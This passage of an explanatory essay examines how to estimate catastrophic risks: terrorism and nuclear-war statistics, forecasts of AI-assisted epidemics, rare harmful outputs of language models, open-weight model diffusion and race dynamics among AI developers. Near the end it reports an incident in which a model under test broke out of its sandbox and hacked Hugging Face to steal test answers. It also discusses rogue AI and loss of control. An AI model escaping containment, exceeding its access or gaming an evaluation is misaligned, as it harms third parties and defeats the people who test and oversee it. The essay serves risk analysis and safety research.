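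They removed that attack and fitted a curve to the others that had killed at least ten people. One curve that fits is a power law, in which the share of attacks with exactly x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). They found α to be about 2.4, so the share with at least x deaths falls as x^(−1.4). Attacks that kill at least 100 people are therefore about 25 times as rare as those that kill at least ten. To allow for chance in the data, they redrew the set of attacks at random 10,000 times, fitted the curve each time and averaged the results.

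With this curve, each deadly attack has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number of attacks that large is 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30 percent. Estimating from the data where the power law begins raised the result to 35 percent. Two other curves gave 19 and 11 percent. Statistical tests did not show which curve was best, so the estimate is a range of 11 to 35 percent, which is too high to call such an attack a freak event.

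Clauset and Woodard then forecast the chance of another attack of that size from 2012 to 2021.

| Deadly attacks per year | Chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4–12% |
| 2,000 (the level of 2007) | 19–46% |
| 10,000 | 64–94% |

No such attack took place. In the middle scenario, the chance of a decade without one was 54 to 81 percent, so this outcome does little to confirm or refute the method.

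The method assumes that the sizes of attacks are independent and come from a distribution that does not change. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that statisticians who discussed the paper questioned this assumption, and Clauset and Woodard call it foolish to believe it in a very strong sense. But they have some evidence for it over the period they studied. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, yet the share that killed ten or more people stayed at about 8 percent.

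Extending the curve to much larger attacks is less reliable. At 2,000 attacks a year, the power law implies an attack with at least a million deaths about once in 70,000 years. The other two curves fall faster and would make such an attack much rarer, although all three fit the same data. Nearly all the attacks in the database used guns, fire or explosives, which cannot kill a million people in one attack. A contagious virus could, so attacks using one might follow a different curve.

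In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call this mistake the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance program already asks insurers to do something similar. One of its scenarios specifies a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the wind speed. The probabilities would still be judgments, but analysts would at least have considered events missing from the record.

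### Near misses and nuclear war

Nuclear war has no long record of smaller cases, so analysts have turned to crises and false alarms that could have led to one. In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war from crises like the Cuban missile crisis by multiplying four numbers. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 percent a year. One of the three did, so he put the chance that such an event leads to a crisis at one in three. He then assumed a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale nuclear war.

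The product is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year, or 2 to 39 percent over a century. Hellman left out other routes to war, so the total would be higher. Carl Lundgren, who also worked from close calls, concluded in 2013 that the chance of a nuclear war during the first 66 years of the nuclear age was above 50 percent. That implies an average of more than 1 percent a year.

The clean record does little to distinguish between these figures. The chance of 81 clean years is 98 percent at Hellman's low estimate, 67 percent at his high one and about 43 percent at 1.05 percent a year. The estimates depend almost entirely on how likely each close call was to end in war, which is very uncertain. By the exact form of the rule of three, ten independent close calls without a war put the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of war in each at 26 percent. With a single crisis as serious as the one over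 Cuba, the limit is 95 percent.

Bostrom cites two political scientists who doubt that the danger was ever that great. Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because everyone can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. John Mueller argued that fears of nuclear weapons have been exaggerated and that the major powers had little wish for another world war anyway. On their view, the close calls ended peacefully because leaders had strong reasons to avoid war, rather than by luck.

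If, as Waltz's argument suggests, each new nuclear state makes the others more careful, the chance per state falls as the number of states grows, and multiplying a fixed chance by that number overstates the risk. But fear of retaliation restrains only people who make a deliberate choice and care about surviving. It does much less to prevent a false alarm, and nothing to deter someone in the apocalyptic residual.

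### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

When a danger has no useful record, researchers often ask people to forecast it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Accidents counted as well as attacks. Participants also estimated what the chance would be if AI had reached certain abilities.

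The experts' median annual estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Over a decade, those rates would give chances of about 3 percent and 14 percent. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the experts' median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, these safeguards could remove most of the added risk.

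A later experiment tested part of the reasoning behind such forecasts. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

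| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to succeed on the written test later than it did, but they overestimated how soon it would help novices in the lab. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the largest errors. But the trial was small and success was rare, with about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. It also didn't test newer models.

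The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate would be 0.7 percent.

These numbers don't fit well with the 2025 study. AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 percent when the second group of forecasters made their estimates, yet their median was still 0.3 percent. The groups and the questions differ, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap still suggests that people who say a milestone would greatly change the risk may not change their estimates to match once it has passed.

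A median also doesn't show how widely forecasters disagree. Before the trial results, a quarter of the forecasters gave the outbreak a chance of 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave it 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. For AI catastrophes in general, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades with experts' median estimate of a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

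### Turning forecasts for 2100 into yearly hazards

Long-range forecasts usually give the chance that something happens by a certain date, but most calculations in an estimate need a yearly rate. The economist Clancy (2024) had to make this conversion in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* to decide whether faster science does more good than harm. The forecasts came from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which about 170 superforecasters and experts answered 59 questions. They first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, then with the other group, and could revise their answers each time.

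One question asked for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 0.25 percent by 2030, 1.5 percent by 2050 and 4 percent by 2100. The experts' was 1.22, 8 and 10.25 percent. Suppose that F₁ is the forecast for one date and F₂ the forecast for a date T years later. If the hazard rate is constant between them, it equals

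**h = ln[(1 − F₁) / (1 − F₂)] / T**

The ratio compares the chance of having escaped up to the first date with the chance of having escaped up to the second. For the experts between 2030 and 2050, it is 0.9878/0.92. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 20 years gives 0.36 percent a year. The same formula, applied to the tournament's forecasts for engineered pathogens and for all others, gives these yearly rates:

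| Period | Engineered, superforecasters | Engineered, experts | Other pathogens, superforecasters | Other pathogens, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.21% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

Spreading the experts' 10.25 percent evenly over 78 years would give 0.14 percent a year and hide the peak before 2050. Clancy treats such a rise as evidence that both groups expect a "time of perils" in biology. The fall after 2050 is less certain than it looks. Each forecast is a separate median, so the difference between two medians may not match what any one person believed. Forecasters may also have given too little thought to whether their answers for 2050 and 2100 were consistent.

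The tournament offered prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, it could reward participants only for predicting each other's answers. Clancy still regards the tournament's forecasts as the best available, and the amount of debate behind them is a good reason to take them seriously. But the participants still disagreed after the debate. Clancy estimates that the yearly risk of extinction was 140 times as high in the experts' forecasts as in the superforecasters'.

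Clancy leans toward the superforecasters. Someone who finds the two groups equally credible should average their estimates, which gives a figure about 70 times the superforecasters' and half the experts'. The weighted average falls to a tenth of the experts' figure only if one is more than 90 percent confident that the superforecasters are right. The result of Clancy's model depends largely on which group one believes. In the model, the ordinary harms of biotechnology are too small to outweigh the benefits of science, but the extinction risk that the experts estimate could outweigh them if the long-run future matters enough.

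### What these numbers can bear

Engineers check flood models against records of past floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, because the catastrophe has not happened and the model is meant to help prevent it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what such models are useful for.

The participants thought many current estimates are lower bounds. An analyst can model only a few of the ways AI might cause a disaster, so the total leaves out the rest. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. Proving that a system's risk stays below a limit of, say, 1 in 100,000 a year requires an upper bound, which is much harder to produce.

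Rankings may be more reliable than absolute numbers. Two models might produce estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks that differ tenfold, but still rank two safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different assumptions and treating the differences between their results as information. Participants suggested estimating absolute figures by combining many weak pieces of evidence, to get at least the right order of magnitude.

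For example, Righetti estimated a 0.15 percent yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The two forecasting studies had medians of 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year for an epidemic with any human cause and at least 100,000 deaths. These similar results support a rough estimate of a few tenths of a percent a year more than any single figure. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they all depend on the judgment of similar experts, who may share the same mistakes.

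Adding detail to a model does not necessarily make it better. Going from five uncertain inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be linked from 10 to 45. Most modelers assume that none are linked, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has three steps and a novice using AI has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 1 in 1,000 if the steps are independent, but 1 in 10 if the same skill decides all three.

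Some researchers now use AI models as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), shows forecasts of catastrophe from several leading models, which search for evidence and update their forecasts every week. This makes it easy to ask many questions and repeat them as conditions change. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the danger of AI systems, since there are few outcomes to check the answers against.

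Researchers can still test parts of a model. The Active Site trial measured one input, how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, and most forecasters had predicted it incorrectly. The workshop's participants favored more such experiments and a written list of the assumptions behind each number. They wanted modelers to revise an estimate as soon as one of those assumptions fails or a much more capable AI model appears, rather than wait for a scheduled review.

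## Working out what further AI developers and systems add to the risk

A new AI developer can add to the risk of catastrophe in three ways. Its systems might cause one themselves, they might help people who want to cause one, and competition from the newcomer might make other developers less careful.

Suppose that two developers' systems each have a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year and that human attackers have a combined rate of 0.1 percent, for a total of 0.5 percent. When a third developer enters, all three rush, and each now has a rate of 0.3 percent. The newcomer's models also help attackers, whose rate doubles to 0.2 percent. The total is now 1.1 percent, an increase of 0.6 percentage points. The newcomer's own systems account for 0.3 points of the increase, its rivals' haste for 0.2, and the attackers for 0.1. A developer that checks only how its own systems behave would therefore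 miss half of the risk it adds.

### A superintelligence as one more actor

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argued that an AI system far more intelligent than humans might add very little to the danger. In his view, intelligence cannot hurt anyone without a means of destruction, such as nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, and people already control those. A superintelligence would therefore be one more actor able to end civilization, in addition to the people who already can.

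His example has 3,000 molecular biologists with that ability, each with a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The median survival time of civilization is then 231 years. If a superintelligence with the same yearly chance joins them, the median falls by only 28 days. For E people with a yearly chance P, the loss in years is

**Loss of median survival ≈ 0.7 / [E(E + 1)P]**

The loss shrinks with the square of E. With 30,000 biologists, the median is only 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

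The argument depends on giving the AI system the same P as a biologist. Sotos also considers more dangerous systems, and counts one actor with 100 times the usual P as 100 ordinary actors.

| Yearly chance that the AI system ends civilization | Equivalent number of biologists | Median survival | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 231 years | 28 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 224 years | 7 years |
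| 1 in 1,800 | 560 | 195 years | 36 years |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 13 years | 218 years |

The third row comes from a 2008 survey of researchers, who estimated a 5 percent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. Sotos raised this to 5 percent a year to allow for a very hostile system. At that rate, the one AI system is about 17 times as dangerous as all 3,000 biologists together.

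Sotos replies that a world with 50,000 people able to end civilization is closer and more likely than a hostile superintelligence. He counts 180,000 frequent authors in genetics. If that many people had the ability, the median time until civilization ends would already be under four years, and the hostile system would shorten it by only about ten months. But nobody has shown that even one person has this ability today. If nobody does, and the AI system finds a means that people lack, the system accounts for all of the risk.

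He also points out that a new source of danger can add less when the risk is already high. If biologists already had a 99 percent chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. But in his main example, the 3,000 biologists have only a 6 percent chance over 20 years, and the hostile system raises it to 66 percent. Even if the human risk were 99 percent, that would be a poor reason to ignore AI, because the danger from AI would remain after vaccines or better controls had reduced the danger from people.

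Another of his examples shows how much one unusual actor can matter. He counts 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars, which might be enough to pay for a civilization-ending virus. If each has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of doing so, the median time until one of them does is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15 percent yearly chance, the median falls to 4.2 years.

His practical advice is more convincing than the claim in his title. He recommends making viruses harder to build or easier to stop, which would reduce the danger from both people and AI systems. He also warns about "savant" software, which is better than humans at only one or a few tasks. If such software raised the number of capable biologists from 3,000 to 30,000, it would cut the median from 231 years to 23, even if it never acted on its own.

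### Counting models, copies or uses

Sotos adds a single superintelligence to his list, but a company can run many copies of one model, and people can use them billions of times a day. Whether to count models, copies or uses depends on what would cause the catastrophe.

If the cause is a flaw in the model itself, such as a harmful goal it acquired in training, every copy has the flaw, so the model counts once, like the thousand actors with a shared fault. If the cause is a random slip, each use is a separate attempt, because language models choose their words partly at random. The same request can get a safe answer a thousand times and a dangerous one the next time. If the cause is a person who deliberately removes a model's safeguards, the number of such people matters more than the number of models.

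Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would lead to catastrophe within the year, and each use has a one in ten trillion chance of causing a catastrophe by a random slip. At a billion uses a day, the chance of catastrophe over the year is about 4.5 percent. If the number of uses doubles, the chance rises to 8 percent. If two separately trained models, each with its own 1 percent chance of a flaw, share the original billion uses, the chance is 5.5 percent. Running more copies of the same model to handle the same uses doesn't change the chance.

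The second model adds a full percentage point of risk only if its flaws are independent of the first model's. Two developers that train on similar data with similar methods might produce the same flaw, and the second model would then add less.

### Rare failures across billions of queries

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before its release. If 10,000 queries produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the chance of one per query. At a billion queries a day, that limit would allow up to 300,000 dangerous answers a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) says that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

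In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They defined a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. The formula for actors with unequal chances then gives the chance of at least one such answer across a set of queries, with each query treated as an actor.

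A few queries can account for most of the risk. Suppose one query in 100,000 has a 50 percent chance of getting a dangerous answer and the rest have none. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 1 percent chance of including such a query. A million queries from users would include about ten of them and produce about five dangerous answers.

Jones and colleagues therefore study the most dangerous queries in a test, the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. The points for the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line, and extending that line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

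They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of getting at least one specified harmful answer were less accurate, typically wrong by a factor of about 20 even with 1,000 test queries.

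A factor of 20 is still useful when the alternative is to assume that a clean test means no risk. But the largest extrapolation in these experiments was about a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but an attacker can keep changing the question until something works.

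In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often five fairly small models with safety training gave harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For the safest model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

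Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful and each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one.

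A footnote in their paper treats an expected number as a probability. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a million queries is about 63 percent. The footnote gives this chance as 1, which is the expected number of harmful answers.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by changing a model's weights instead of its activity. On the smaller of the two models tested, estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were usually off by no more than a factor of about 16. Both models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the events were easy to check, such as whether a given word or part of a word appears. Extending the method to a long plan by a leading AI agent would be much harder.

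These studies measure bad outputs, and almost all bad outputs fall far short of a catastrophe. A dangerous answer adds to the cumulative probability only if it is correct, reaches someone willing to use it, and leads to a successful attack. An estimate that multiplied billions of queries by the chance of a harmful answer would mostly count answers to curious people who meant no harm. However, a determined person can retry thousands of times. A company can notice this and close the account, but only if the model runs on its own computers.

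### How soon others can run the same capability

Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model privately. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers cannot recall these models after release and that users can bypass built-in safeguards, for example by further training. The spread of open-weight models therefore affects how many people could use AI for an attack.

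Open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026. It performed about as well on short hacking tasks as a leading closed model from February 2026, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as one from November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. An October 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

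For general ability, the research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier average was three months, so the gap has not clearly narrowed outside hacking. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. CAISI, a US government center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

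None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, which also require laboratory skill. But they do suggest that an estimate for the next few years should not assume that developers will always control the abilities of today's best closed models.

Lower prices, like wider access, can let attackers make more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the open models that match older closed ones are much cheaper to run. One comparison does not show how fast prices fall each year. But if each attempt costs a tenth as much, an attacker with a fixed budget can make ten times as many. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raises the chance of at least one success from about 10 percent to 63 percent.

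### When one willing user is enough

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes an extreme case in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argues that if a method for building one becomes widely accessible, one or a few genocidal people are enough to build it. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge amounts of money and expertise and destroy only one city or region per bomb.

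Bengio describes a catastrophe that takes one act, rather than the hundreds in the easy nukes example. Even a very low success rate among the roughly 8,200 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would then make it likely. Screening the few specialists who knew the recipe would help only until it leaked.

The weak point is the assumption that such a recipe will exist and work. Bengio argues that people will be able to build a rogue AI once they know how to build superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligent system is safe. He accepts that this does not prove anyone will build a rogue AI. A recipe might also need so much computing power that only companies and governments could follow it, at least for some years.

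Bengio adds that a rogue AI could arise without any genocidal person. A military or a company might give a system more autonomy to gain an advantage, and the system might cause great harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. An estimate has to include such accidents too. But when a person deliberately builds a rogue AI, the two make a single attempt, and listing them as separate actors would count it twice.

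### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society should make the most of the time before a dangerous capability spreads. She was responding to the view that the world has too many potential attackers to let very capable AI become widely available. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the period between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. She thinks preparing during that period is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread.

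A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had also argued that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related comparison with nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is scarcer than anything needed to make software.

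Preparation keeps the total risk from rising only if it reduces each attacker's chance of success at least as fast as the number of attackers grows. Suppose that releasing an open-weight model raises the number of capable attackers tenfold, and that defenders can halve each attacker's chance every two months. In ten months they would cut it by a factor of 32, more than enough to offset the new attackers. If they had only four months, they would cut it by a factor of four, and the expected number of successful attacks would rise to two and a half times its original level.

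A buffer of four to seven months may be long enough to fix many software flaws, but it is very short for building vaccine factories or replacing old hospital equipment. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Toner's approach is therefore most convincing for dangers that people can reduce quickly, or for capabilities that take years to spread. Slowing the spread would still be valuable for a danger like Bengio's recipe, where one success is enough and no defense may be ready, because it lengthens the buffer.

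### A race between three developers

Competition could make every developer's systems more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research. The economist Li Gan (2026) modeled this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from the first AI system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Catastrophe here means a disastrous failure or loss of control over AI during that period.

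Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. The hazard rate is

**(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)**

where S is the amount of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual level adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 percent. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new advance, but it also leaves people exposed to each stage for longer.

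Gan measures the balance between these effects by the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. If a common rule sets everyone's pace, the developers' only gain from finishing a month sooner is getting their money sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent a month. They therefore benefit from slowing down as long as another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

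When n developers race, each one slows down only if the value of a month is at least

**n × r + κ × (n − 1) × π**

Here r is the 0.25 percent, κ is how strongly a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. The first term is n times r because each developer adds danger for everyone but counts only the threat to itself. The second term is the reward for getting ahead of rivals. In Gan's main case, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. For three developers, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent, so each needs a month of delay to be worth about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

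| Case | Share of computing power used to make AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

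Progress continues at a research share of 0.06 percent only because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would make it almost 3,000 times as large after 69 months. The second row may be more realistic, because a country that slowed down for years could lose its lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan cites an estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

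One developer slowing down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, audits that raised every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent would lower the risk to about 54 percent, but part of the benefit would be lost because the developers would also race faster.

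### Why more developers raise the total

The rise from 53 to 75 to 81 percent comes entirely from racing. In the main case, Gan assumes that if all developers work at the same pace, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many there are. But each new developer gives the others one more rival to beat, and each then takes into account a smaller share of the danger. The value a month must have before a developer is willing to slow down rises from 5.0 percent with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

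It may be more natural to assume that each developer brings its own hazard, as in the calculation for independent actors. The effect on total risk is then less obvious, because adding developers can make each one slow down. When more companies share the market, the prize is a smaller part of the industry's total value, and this can outweigh the effect of having more rivals. In the cases Gan calculated, with one to five developers, total risk still rose with each added developer. Those calculations used one set of inputs, and the result may not hold for others.

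### Why sharing every finding ends the race

The race would stop if every developer immediately published every finding about AI capabilities. All of them would work from the same knowledge, so research could not put anyone ahead. With three developers, each would have a one in three chance of winning the prize, no matter how fast it worked.

Sharing also makes each developer take full account of the danger it adds. When three developers work separately, one that speeds up alone gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but causes only a third of the hazard that all three would add by speeding up. When they share everything, each contributes a third of the common progress, so one that speeds up alone gets a third of the benefit and causes a third of the hazard. Each developer then faces the same balance of benefit and hazard as the whole industry, so it prefers the pace of the common rule,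 and the period again lasts 69 months.

Gan notes that real sharing would fall short of this. A delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, companies can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what others publish. Sharing would also help people who want to use the findings to cause harm. Gan's model leaves them out because it covers only catastrophes caused by loss of control. Immediate publication might end the race, but it would also remove much of the delay that Toner wants to use for preparation.

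### The 75 percent is an input

The 75 percent chance that a race between three developers ends in catastrophe is an input to Gan's model. It comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the model's hazard to match it. The 18 months and the 50 percent research share are also inputs. Gan calls the numbers a scenario and says they are not estimates of the real risk.

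Gan also ran the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. It divides the cumulative hazard by about seven, compared with about 23 in the main case, so even the relative benefit of slowing down depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give medians of only 5 to 10 percent for such a catastrophe. If the chance is below about 12 percent, developers in the model never choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes, however strong the competition.

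The effect of safety research is just as uncertain. Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much it lowers the hazard, and chose a value for the model that fits another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. If safety research had no effect in the model, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would let developers go at full speed.

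## Judging whether many AI systems keep one another in check

Each new developer's systems add failures to the total, but they might also stop failures elsewhere. If they stop enough, a world with many AI systems could be safer than a world with one. Supporters of openly shared AI have argued this for more than a decade, mostly without numbers.

### The case for many systems

OpenAI's founders made this argument when they announced the organization in December 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes OpenAI's website, which said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which Elon Musk compared a world of many AIs with a world of a few and said "We think probably many is good." The interviewer asked whether giving AI away would also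 help a Dr. Evil. Sam Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he thought that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He was more worried about a single system far more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the journalist Billy Perrigo that if someone builds an AI to dominate others, "it's my good AI against your bad AI," and smarter, good systems will take down the bad one, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could run the same AI. LeCun answered that American police keep a legal monopoly on force even though many people own powerful weapons.

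LeCun's comparison depends on the good systems being smarter. That is plausible while large companies have better models than attackers do, but publishing the best models would narrow the gap. In 2023, according to Business Insider, he gave a different reason not to worry, which was that terrorists would need 2,000 specialized chips that nobody could detect, along with money and talented staff. Very large projects may still require all of this, but by late 2026 people were already using cheap open models to help them hack into organizations.

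An accident in July 2026 revived the debate. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The model broke out of its closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Within days, many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and dozens joined an alliance led by Nvidia to build open tools for cyber defense. Anthropic did not sign the letter (Perrigo 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

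Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that the attack showed why defenders need open models. According to a Chinese news report by 鲍 (Bao), *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, Hugging Face's investigators first used a commercial tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool blocked their questions because its safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker asking for help. They finished the work with an open-weight model whose safeguards they could set themselves. Willison also thinks that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

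The case shows that a capable system doesn't protect anyone if defenders can't use it. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights, because a company could instead give verified defenders a less restricted version of a closed model. Bengio fears that a few genocidal people could build a rogue AI, but in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* he still credits open-weight models with speeding up safety research and spreading power more widely.

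### The most careless developer

Alexander's 2015 objection began with a story set in the 1920s. Rich and powerful people fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can make from Model T engine parts, and they send instructions to every household. But a mistake in building the bomb blows up half the world, and within a week the whole world is destroyed.

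He thought open AI research could fail in the same way. A careful developer might discover how to build a superintelligence and spend years testing the design before building it. If she published her findings, a careless rival could build it at once. Openness would therefore let "the most careless person in the world" determine how soon it was built. Other people's good AIs would not help, because the first superintelligence might escape everyone's control before anyone else had one.

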